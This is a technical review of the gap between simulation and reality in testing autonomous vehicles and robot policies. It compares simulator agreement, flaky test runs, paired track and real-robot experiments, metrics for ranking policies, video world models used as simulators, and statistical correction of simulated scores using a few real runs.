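These savings were measured on a car whose failures were easy to predict, because it followed a simple rule that ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the street. The first three "detailed" simulators were each the simple simulator with one feature restored. The results show that a search can carry over between simulators that differ in these ways, but they are weaker evidence about a complete driving system.

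Koren and colleagues also warn that starting from an abstract failure biases the search away from failures that exist only in the detailed simulator. This bias is acceptable when the goal is to find one instructive failure, but it could make an estimate of how often the car fails far too low.

### Detailed simulators disagree with each other

All these studies treat the detailed simulator as the reference. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested that assumption by comparing two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, both of which model sensors and physics closely. The system under test was PeVi, which uses a camera to warn drivers about pedestrians. The researchers used a search program to generate 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, then ran each set in the other. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly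 hit the pedestrian and PeVi hadn't detected them.

Of the 229 violations found in PreScan, 78 (34 per cent) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 per cent) recurred in PreScan. When passes are also counted, the two simulators agreed on 53 per cent of the scenarios generated in PreScan and 94 per cent of those generated in Pro-SiVIC. An agreement rate therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the simulators, and SimFusion's 78.5 per cent could have been quite different with another set of braking and cut-in tests.

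The researchers made the scenes as alike as they could, with a straight road, no buildings and no shadows, but some differences remained, including the pedestrian's clothes and running style. Sensing explains only part of the disagreement between the simulators. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 45 did so because PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. In the other 106, the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close.

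Broad conclusions were more stable than individual verdicts. In both simulators, every generated scenario with a car speed of at least 72 kilometres per hour was a violation. Some measurements transferred better than others. When Borg and colleagues reran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's smallest distance from the warning zone changed by at most a metre in 87 per cent of them. The time to collision, which PeVi gets from the simulated sensors, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator and choosing measures that depend little on a simulator's internal models.

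If two detailed simulators can differ this much, a mismatch between an abstract and a detailed one isn't necessarily the fault of the abstraction.

### Repeat runs that change the verdict

A detailed simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times. They used five combinations of simulator and driving software, with 1,000 tests for four combinations and 100 for the slowest. On an empty single-lane road in BeamNG, about 1 per cent of tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In BeamNG with other traffic, 74 per cent did so on the requirement to keep a safe distance from other vehicles. For Pylot, a driving system running in CARLA, 6 per cent did so on that requirement.

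Because the same test can give different results each time it runs, repeating tests can greatly increase the number of failures a tester reports. In 1,000 random Pylot tests, running each test once revealed 19 failures to keep a safe distance, while running each ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 66. For lane keeping in BeamNG with traffic, the count rose from 240 to 669. If a tester compares two search methods using different numbers of repeats, the one with more repeats could wrongly appear to be better.

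Discarding obviously broken runs would not solve the problem. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 unstable tests in CARLA and found a physically impossible event in only one, where the streets disappeared. More often, the car behaved believably in every run but hit another vehicle in only some.

According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025) that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially unstable. The causes included bugs and the way the simulator draws its images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names two other causes of instability, physics calculations and concurrent programs whose order of execution can vary between runs.

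Abstract simulators have an advantage in repeatability. For example, a bicycle model that advances in fixed steps produces the same positions every time, as long as the driving software gives the same commands.

Unstable runs also limit how closely any other simulator can match the detailed one. Suppose a scenario fails in 10 per cent of its detailed runs. Even an abstract simulator that always gives the more common result, a pass, will disagree with a single detailed run 10 per cent of the time. Two detailed runs will disagree with each other 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Sorokin and colleagues saw little instability in preliminary experiments and reran scenarios whose results were inconsistent, so instability probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement they found. Researchers could measure how much it contributes by running every scenario twice in the detailed simulator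 and reporting how often those runs agree alongside how often the two simulators agree.

Other researchers use disagreement between simulators as a warning sign. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes the idea that a test verdict is more reliable when two simulators produce the same one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested this idea on lane-keeping software. Combining two general-purpose simulators, with priority given to failures that appeared in both, predicted failures better than using either alone. The predictions were again compared with results from a simulator, this time a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a particular physical machine.

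### A second simulator as stand-in reality

Researchers who design robot swarms have compared this approach with tests on physical robots. They usually develop the control software automatically in one simulator, and it often does worse on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, examined whether a second simulation model could predict the drop. They call this model a pseudo-reality because it stands in for the real world during evaluation. A pseudo-reality can differ only slightly from the original model. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* keeps the same simulator but alters the noise in the robots' sensors and wheels and how often their messages get lost.

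Ligot and Birattari collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all already tested on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. They measured error by dividing the difference between the predicted and real scores by the real score, then squaring the result. With the simulator used for design, the median error was 1.0, equivalent to predicting that a swarm will collect 20 objects when it collects 10. With the second model, it was 0.26, equivalent to predicting about 15.

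The second model was much less useful for choosing between controllers. Across 43,520 pairs, it picked the one that did better in reality 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the design simulator. When both controllers came from the same general approach, neither model reached 50 per cent. When they came from different approaches, the second model was right 67 per cent of the time and the design simulator 51 per cent.

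Nearly all of the reduction in error came from evolved neural networks, whose median error fell from almost 26 to 1. For controllers written by people or assembled by a program from ready-made behaviours, both models had a median error of 0.1 or less. The neural networks had probably adapted to details of the design simulator that the second model removed.

The second model helped because it was different from the first, not because it was more realistic. When Ligot and Birattari used it to design new controllers, these lost about as much performance on real robots as controllers designed in the original simulator. The evolved networks lost 86 per cent of their simulated score with the second model and 81 per cent with the first. A developer who has tuned a planner in one abstract simulator could likewise learn something from testing it in another that is no more detailed. The benefit should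 be smaller if the planner was not tuned in either simulator.

The researchers had chosen the second model by hand because it reproduced the performance drop on two earlier missions, which may have favoured it. But models they drew at random from a range of noise settings also had lower error than the design simulator, with a median error of 0.41 for a single model and about 0.3 for the median of 50 models. *Towards applied swarm robotics* calls the approach a partial remedy that cannot guarantee reliability on real robots, and Ligot and Birattari don't expect it to replace physical tests.

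### Failures that both simulators leave out

In SimFusion's results, a confirmed failure is one that occurred in CARLA or BeamNG.tech, and it may still not occur on a road. A missed failure is harder to discover if both simulators omit its cause. Suppose mud on a real laser scanner hides a pedestrian. The abstract simulator supplies her exact position, the detailed simulator models the scanner with a clean lens, and the car stops in time in both. The scenario then counts as a pass in both simulators, and a classifier trained on such cases learns to treat the abstract simulator as reliable for them.

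Making an abstract and a detailed simulator more alike can raise their agreement without making either more accurate. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared several ways of testing a car, some of which used a real vehicle, and found that failures do not always transfer between them. It traced the mismatches to differences in sensing, in how the vehicle carries out commands and in how it behaves as a result. Tests on physical machines are needed to find the failures that every simulator omits.

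## The same tests run in simulation and on real vehicles

The study of the weeding robot Oz compared the causes of failure in virtual and real fields. Researchers in autonomous driving have also run paired tests, in which they simulate a scenario and then recreate it with a real vehicle.

Most of these comparisons use detailed simulators, but they are still relevant to abstract ones because they help researchers tell whether a wrong verdict came from the simulated sensing, the simulated motion or the test setup.

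### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving Lincoln at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed its path, pausing partway. The team first described this scenario in Scenic, a programming language for defining a set of situations and how likely each one is. Their program fixed the starting positions and the pedestrian's walking speed, 1 metre per second. The pedestrian set off after 7 to 15 seconds, walked 4 to 7 metres before stopping, and hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds, with all values in each range equally likely.

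The safety rule required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian throughout the run. A program called VerifAI chose values for the three numbers, simulated each case and recorded the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres. A negative result is a failure, and a positive result is the distance to spare.

The simulations ran in SVL on a digital copy of the test site, built from laser scans and photographs. The real car's driving software, Apollo, controlled the simulated car. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2 per cent failed.

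Track tests were far slower. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs, so the team chose only seven cases. Two had failed in simulation, three were marginal passes with values close to those of failing cases, and two were robust passes surrounded by other passes. On the track, a motorised pulley pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
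|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginal pass | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures (62.5 per cent) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs based on simulated passes, 14 (93.3 per cent) were safe. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the track results, and each run was independent, the chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among the simulated failures would have been less than 1 in 100. This is good evidence that the simulator helped the team choose worthwhile track tests.

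The one unsafe marginal run was a missed failure. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs but stayed more than 5.7 metres away in the other two. The only hint of the unsafe run was that similar cases had failed.

### When the real run is a different test

Both cases that failed in simulation passed at least once on the track. Including the marginal case, three of the seven cases produced both safe and unsafe track runs. A simulator that gives one verdict per case could therefore have matched at most 19 of the 23 track runs, and this one matched 19. The mismatches in this small sample may reflect variation on the track more than errors in the simulator.

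Some of that variation came from the equipment. The dummy could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand. Fremont and colleagues list other possible causes of mismatch: errors in the car's starting position, imprecise physics, sparser laser data in the simulator, and different timing because Apollo ran on different computers.

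To reduce the effect of the equipment, the team simulated the runs again using timings from the track recordings. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. An error of 1 metre at a single point counts as 1, and so does a delay of 1 second throughout. For the four runs with good position data, the real path was on average 5 to 11 units from the simulated ones, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only about 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope accurately.

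A proven limit on this distance, much like Girard and Pappas's δ, would let some safety guarantees carry over to the real car. But the largest margin in the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, so if the error could reach 5 metres, no guarantee would carry over. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was realistic enough to produce broadly similar runs but too inaccurate to support guarantees about the real car.

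The system under test can also differ between settings. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving car, with its digital twin. They tested three neural network designs that steer using camera images. For each design, they trained one network on simulated images and another on real ones, so any mismatch between the virtual and physical cars could come from the training data as well as the simulator. Developers usually want to know whether one finished system will behave the same way in both settings, and this experiment gives only indirect evidence about that.

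### Similar steering, different paths

Stocco and colleagues first had each network drive 50 laps of an indoor track in normal conditions. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with no other traffic. They compared three measurements: the steering angle, the car's distance from the centre line, and the network's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, they randomly switched off parts of the network, repeated the prediction and recorded how much the predictions varied.

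The distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable. The distances from the centre line differed for all three network designs, although the difference was negligible for one of them. The real car took less smooth paths, and the networks were generally more uncertain on it than in simulation.

Similar steering commands can produce different paths because the car's motors, tyres and delays affect how it moves. Comparing distributions of steering angles also ignores their order. A car that steers left for a second and then right ends up in a different place from one that steers right and then left, even though both use the same angles for the same time. A tester who checked only the steering angles would have overestimated how well the simulation matched reality.

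The real car had no instrument to measure its distance from the centre line, so the researchers trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. In a separate check, the network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or 4 per cent of the track's width.

*A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured errors in motion more directly. Its researchers also used a Donkey Car and tracked it with a motion-capture system accurate to less than a millimetre. When they sent the same commands to the real car and its digital twin, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent too far. Its turning radius was 45 per cent too small on left turns and 14 per cent too small on right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator was calibrated using right turns, while the real car steered differently to each side.

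These errors mattered less when the software could correct its course. It steered the simulated and real cars towards a series of points, using each car's current position to choose the next command. Their paths then differed by only 7 to 13 centimetres on most routes, and by 38 centimetres on sharp turns. A simple motion model may therefore be good enough to test whether a car follows a path, even if it poorly predicts the effect of a fixed list of commands.

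### Which failures carried over

The same researchers tested complete driving systems in four settings. In the software-only setting, they simulated the car and its sensors. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, a real car drove around the room, but its software received simulated sensor data for the car's position. In mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects added. In the fourth setting, the car, sensors and obstacles were all real.

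They tested two driving systems and, unlike Stocco and colleagues, used the same trained software in every setting. One was a neural network, trained on real driving, that steered from camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. Both completed every run when the obstacles stood on straight sections of the track. The table shows the failures in harder tests, where the researchers put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, or moved the network to an unfamiliar room.

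| Test | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the bend, the software-only simulator produced only spurious failures for the neural network and missed every failure of the modular system. In the unfamiliar room, it missed every failure of the network. A tester could not correct these results by assuming the simulator was always too strict or always too lenient.

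The network's spurious failures probably came from the simulated images, which looked unlike the real ones it was trained on. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The failures persisted when a real car was used with simulated images, so inaccurate simulation of the car's motion was unlikely to be the main cause. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator seems to have left out the visual changes that confused the network in reality.

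Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real world in all three tests, partly because the car, the room and most of the sensor data were real. The failures themselves did not match exactly. The modular system hit obstacles in the same place in both settings, but it left the lane at slightly different points.

Stocco and colleagues also found errors in both directions. As the cars drove, the researchers corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. Testing three network designs this way gave 285 pairs of simulated and real laps.

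The cars failed in 197 of the simulated laps and 206 of the real ones, but the real failures were more serious. The cars left the track and couldn't return in 191 real laps, compared with 152 simulated ones. The largest difference was for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. With these changes, the cars drove 18 of 45 laps without failure in simulation, but only 7 on the real track.

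Although the totals are close, the simulator was wrong about many individual tests. A follow-up analysis of 86 tests that passed in simulation found that 25 failed on the real car. Given the total number of real passes, this implies that about 18 tests that failed in simulation passed on the real car. (The numbers are approximate because the paper's tables differ slightly on how many simulated laps passed.) The simulator was therefore wrong about whether the car would pass in about 43 of the 285 tests, and right in about 85 per cent. The paper reports only 58 per cent agreement because it also requires failures to match in severity and location on the track.

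The researchers also added adversarial patterns computed to make the networks steer the wrong way. The simulator overstated the effect of these patterns, whereas it had understated the effect of lighting. The cars failed in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 real ones. All 22 real failures also occurred in simulation, so the other 10 simulated failures were spurious. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images makes such finely tuned patterns less effective.

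They also tried to predict which simulated passes would fail on the real car. When they divided the 86 passes at the median uncertainty for each network design, the 42 with higher uncertainty included 21 of the 25 real failures. The 44 with lower uncertainty included the other four. Skipping those 44 tests would cut physical testing by about half. However, the researchers used the same tests to set the dividing lines and to evaluate them, so the method needs to be tried on new tests. It also wouldn't work for these networks in a simulator that produces no camera images.

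### What exact positions hide

One experiment in *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* comes especially close to testing an abstract simulator. After the modular system failed half its real runs on the bend, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' exact positions, both in simulation and on the real car. They repeated the test eight times in each setting.

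All 16 runs passed, and the gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. Despite its errors in acceleration and steering, the simulation correctly predicted that the planner would get a real car past the obstacles when given exact positions. But the complete car had failed because its software detected obstacles too late, and a test with exact positions would miss that failure.

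The more detailed simulation didn't reveal this fault either. It included a virtual depth sensor with the same resolution as the real one, but the modular system passed all eight simulated runs. The simulated sensor data were too clean to cause the late detections. Adding measured detection errors to exact positions might have been more useful for finding this fault than using a detailed sensor model without those errors.

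A simulator with exact positions might still reveal planning and prediction failures like those found in five of the six unsafe runs at GoMentum. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's recordings and attributed four of the runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going ahead. They attributed a fifth to prediction, because the software wrongly expected the pedestrian to walk around the car. In the sixth, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

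A simulator with exact positions can run the planning and prediction software, so it could in principle have exposed five of these six problems. It would have missed the sixth, which caused the only collision. The number exposed may be lower than five, because the causes are the researchers' hypotheses. Unstable detections could have contributed to Apollo's indecision, and a simulator with exact positions might then not have reproduced some of the planning failures.

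### How much real-world evidence there is

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. In 55 of them, researchers compared their results with a reference in which the surroundings, sensing and vehicle control were all real. Fifty of these, only about a fifth of all the studies reviewed, included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and the other five used recordings. Some of the remaining studies had some real parts.

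Evidence about test verdicts is scarcer. In the review, 107 studies compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass or fail rates or how often the automated system disengaged. A study can show that simulated images look more realistic without showing that a car would pass or fail the same tests in simulation and on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for collections of paired runs that report all four combinations of simulated and real verdicts.

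Other researchers can rarely check the published results in detail, because 80 per cent of the studies released no code, data or other material. The review excluded industrial reports, so it doesn't show how many paired tests companies have run privately.

The paired studies are small. If the eight track runs of simulated failures were independent, five unsafe runs would be compatible with a true unsafe share of anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. The eight runs came from only two cases, so they are even weaker evidence about other simulated failures. The modular car failed in four of eight real runs and none of eight simulated ones, which suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. If both settings had the same failure rate, all four failures would occur in the real runs about one time in 26. The researchers also kept repeating the real test until they had at least four successes,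 which makes the 50 per cent failure rate harder to interpret.

The two Donkey Car studies are not fully independent either. Stocco worked on both, and a weakness of this type of car or its simulator could affect both sets of results.

The conditions were also mild. GoMentum's urban zone has mostly flat streets and a speed limit below 30 miles per hour, and the dummy moved in a straight line. The Donkey Cars drove indoors at 0.6 metres per second. At that speed, a turn with a radius of 1.1 metres requires a sideways acceleration of only about 0.3 metres per second squared, or 3 per cent of gravity. Tests this gentle can't show whether a simple motion model still works when a full-size car is close to skidding. None of the tests included other moving vehicles, so they also can't show whether simulated drivers react realistically. In the four-setting comparison, the modular car got its position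 from the motion-capture system even in the real-world runs, so position errors had little chance to cause a failure.

The way researchers choose scenarios makes failure rates especially hard to estimate. At GoMentum, 93.3 per cent of the track runs of simulated passes were safe, but that rate can't be assumed to hold for all simulated passes. Ten of the 15 runs were of marginal cases, which the team had picked because they were close to failures. If one in 15 of all the simulated passes failed on the track, there would be about 85 missed failures among the 1,294 cases, compared with about 16 reproduced ones. None of the five runs of robust passes failed, but even if one in five such runs were unsafe, all five would be safe about a third of the time.

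Testers could get a better estimate by randomly choosing which simulated passes to run on the track, or by weighting the results as in importance sampling. That estimate would still apply only to the pedestrian defined in the Scenic program, who is as likely to hesitate for one second as for three. To estimate how often the car would fail at a real crossing, testers would also need to know how often people there hesitate, and for how long.

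## Whether simulated scores predict real scores

Paired tests like those at GoMentum check a simulator's results on single scenarios, but developers more often work with averages. They want to know whether a simulator can predict, for example, that a robot will succeed in 60 per cent of its real trials, or at least which of several robots will succeed most often.

### Scores, rankings and single runs

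A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions. A simulator matches a policy's score if the policy succeeds about as often in simulation as in reality. It preserves a ranking if the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality, even if their scores differ between the two. It correlates run by run if a policy tends to pass the same trials in simulation and in reality.

*SimFoundry* (2026) generates simulated scenes for robots. When three policies had to store a marker pen, their simulated scores differed from their real scores but ranked the policies in the same order.

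| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| π0 | 48% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

A developer could use the simulated scores to choose correctly between these policies, but the scores understate π0's real success rate by a factor of twelve.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line when each policy's real score is plotted against its simulated score. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 for no linear relation. For the marker task, r is 0.915. Halving every simulated score, or subtracting ten points from each, leaves r unchanged, so r can be high even when the scores don't match. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the policies, and is 1 for this task.

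Neither measure shows how serious a ranking mistake is. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 58 and 20 per cent of real trials. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.01. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of (0 + 0.38 + 0.38)/3, or about 0.25. Spearman's coefficient is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake could lead a developer to discard a good policy for a much worse one.

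A simulator can match a policy's real average score, or rank policies correctly, and still mispredict individual runs, because failures that occur only in simulation can offset failures that occur only in reality. The run-by-run correlation can be zero even when the simulated and real averages are identical. Researchers use "correlation" for comparisons of policy averages and of single runs, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

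### Prediction error as a substitute for driving

Open-loop evaluation is the easiest way to score a driving policy because it needs only recorded driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well these scores predict driving quality. They trained 45 neural networks to steer from camera images. At several stages of training, they measured each network's average squared steering error on recordings of an automated expert driver and its success rate over 25 trips in an unfamiliar simulated town. Among the half with the smallest errors, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude.

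The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recorded driver's steering included deliberate disturbances, and to 0.77 with recordings from three cameras, two of them pointing 30 degrees to the sides. The side images resemble what a car sees after it has started to drift, so they test whether the network would steer back.

Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a brief, large mistake in a turn, which hardly changes an average but can cause a crash. Codevilla and colleagues also tried counting how often the steering was wrong by at least a tenth of the correct angle. Using this score, they identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 using squared error. All the driving took place in CARLA, so the results concern how well recorded data predict driving in a closed-loop simulation,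 not on real roads.

Later comparisons had similar results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores for seven driving methods, again in CARLA. A combined score that includes collisions and progress did correlate, but it ranked some methods in the wrong order because they balance safety and progress differently. *LaWanle* cites a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a planner with hand-written rules. Improvements in open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results on this test.

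Pseudo-simulation is meant to recover some of what open-loop tests lose. In the version that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes, a planner first responds to a recorded scene. It then receives synthetic images that depend on what it did, and plans again. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared two such stages of four seconds each with eight seconds of closed-loop driving in nuPlan, another simulator. The scores correlated strongly across a broad range of planners, particularly learned ones. This supports using the method in place of nuPlan to save computation, but the comparison includes no real driving.

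### Tuning a simulator against a real robot

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether models that do better in it also do better in reality. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre room into Habitat, an indoor navigation simulator, and tested nine navigation models there and on a small wheeled robot. Each model attempted five routes three times in each of three layouts of cardboard obstacles, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones.

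The first test used nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 research competition. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost all the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

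One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. Some models had learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall. The researchers tried the simulator with sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation for success to 0.844 and for the route score to 0.875, and left 5 pairs in the wrong order.

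These improved figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same nine models to choose the best of 22 settings and to report the result. A tenth model might exploit a different flaw. Switching off sliding is justified regardless of its effect on the scores, since real robots don't slide. Removing the noise is harder to justify because the noise model came from measurements of real robots, though Kadian and colleagues suspect that it didn't match the conditions in their room.

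A simulator that wasn't designed to match a particular experiment can give higher scores to systems that perform worse in reality. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared networks that process images for robot controllers. Across four tasks, their scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results. When the simulations mirrored the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

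### Ranking robot arms without copying the world

Li and colleagues aimed to rank policies in the same order as real tests would, rather than reproduce their exact behaviour. Their simulated scenes, called SIMPLER, test policies trained on real images. They pasted photographs of real backgrounds behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects. They also adjusted the simulated robot's joints until recorded commands moved it almost as they had moved the real robot. They used typical values for each material's density and friction instead of measuring the objects.

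Across six policies and three kinds of task, Li and colleagues found an average r of 0.924 between simulated and real scores, and an average MMRV of 0.056. Prediction error on recorded demonstrations was a much worse predictor of real scores, with an average r of 0.308. This repeats Codevilla and colleagues' result, this time with real robots as the reference. The study covered about 1,500 runs, including those on a second robot.

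The team also tried randomising the scenes' appearance and averaging the results. This lowered the average r to 0.778 and the r for opening and closing drawers to 0.486. The policies were already trained and, unlike Jakobi's evolved controllers, had not learned to ignore features that varied. Some were more sensitive to unusual colours than others.

Adding realism to only part of a scene could also make the ranking worse. In a test of three policies on the drawer tasks, the plain simulator had an MMRV of 0.087. Adding real backgrounds and drawer textures without matching the robot's colours raised it to 0.142. Matching the robot's colours as well lowered it to 0.050. With only three policies, one pair ranked in the wrong order could explain the difference.

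The most convincing evidence for SIMPLER is a prediction that the team later checked on a real robot. In simulation, one policy's success rate ranged from 0 to 29.3 per cent depending on the colours of the robot's arm, while a second policy was less sensitive. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and the first policy was again more sensitive.

The correlations are less certain than they look. If we treat the six policies as a random sample, a measured r of 0.94 is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.99. Three of the six were the same policy at different stages of training, including the beginning. Almost any simulator will give a finished policy a better score than an untrained one, and such large differences raise r. Developers usually need to choose between policies that are much closer in performance.

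### Video models used as simulators

More recent studies also use physics simulators. *PolaRiS* (2025) builds its scenes from scans of real rooms, although SimFoundry reports that most policies it tested in PolaRiS scored far below their real success rates. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) covers soft objects, in tasks such as packing toys and threading a rope through a clip. With many simulated runs, the lowest correlation it found between simulated and real success rates was 0.897.

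Other researchers have replaced the physics with a learned video model, often called a world model. The model generates the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. The policy responds to that image with another action, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies and imitated arm movements well, but did poorly at generating realistic contact with objects.

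*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared simulated and real-robot scores for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions, 540 in total. A separate AI model judged success from the generated videos. The simulated scores correlated with the real ones at r = 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. However, the video model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policy never had to react to generated images, and errors in them could not affect its actions.

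*RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside a video model and obtained a ranking close to the one from RoboArena, a shared benchmark on real robots. The correlation with RoboArena improved as the number of trials grew.

Video models can make weak policies look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with 5 real and 11 simulated runs for each combination, and found that both of its video models made the tasks too easy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar error in the video models it used for comparison, and traced it to failed grasps that those models showed as successes. The line it fitted to their results implies that a policy with a real success rate of 10 per cent would score about 18 per cent in simulation, and one at 90 per cent would score about 91, so simulated scores understate the differences between policies. DreamTrue's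 own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy.

A video model can also underrate the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in two video models. Its own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. The other model's scores correlated with the reference scores at r = 0.91, but it gave the three strongest policies about 67, 69 and 67 per cent instead of 79, 82 and 85, and placed the best one slightly below the other two. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both used another simulator as the reference, so these results don't show how well the models predict real robots' scores.

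*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement between simulated and real scores depends on which policies the researchers test. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model, as the wall-sliding robots did. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists rankings, success rates and risks as separate things a video model should get right, but its main measure is a correlation across policies, which can't give a developer a trustworthy success rate for one new policy.

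### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate that rate by combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. Their method, SureSim, adapts a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference. The tester first draws a large set of situations at random from those the robot will face, and simulates all of them. The tester then picks a few of them at random and runs those on the real robot too. Each of these produces a pair of scores, Y from the real run and f from the simulated one. The estimate is

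real average ≈ (average of f over all simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over the pairs).

Suppose 1,000 simulated runs average a score of 0.40. In the 50 situations that the tester also ran for real, the simulated average was 0.42 and the real average was 0.60. The correction is the difference, 0.18, so the estimated real average is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

A constant bias in the simulator changes neither the estimate nor its uncertainty. If the simulator scores every run 0.1 too high, the first average rises by 0.1 and the correction falls by 0.1, so the two changes cancel. The uncertainty depends on how much Y − f varies between pairs, and subtracting 0.1 from every difference doesn't affect that. If the simulator instead scores only runs with slippery objects too high, the differences vary more and the interval widens, but the estimate is still right on average.

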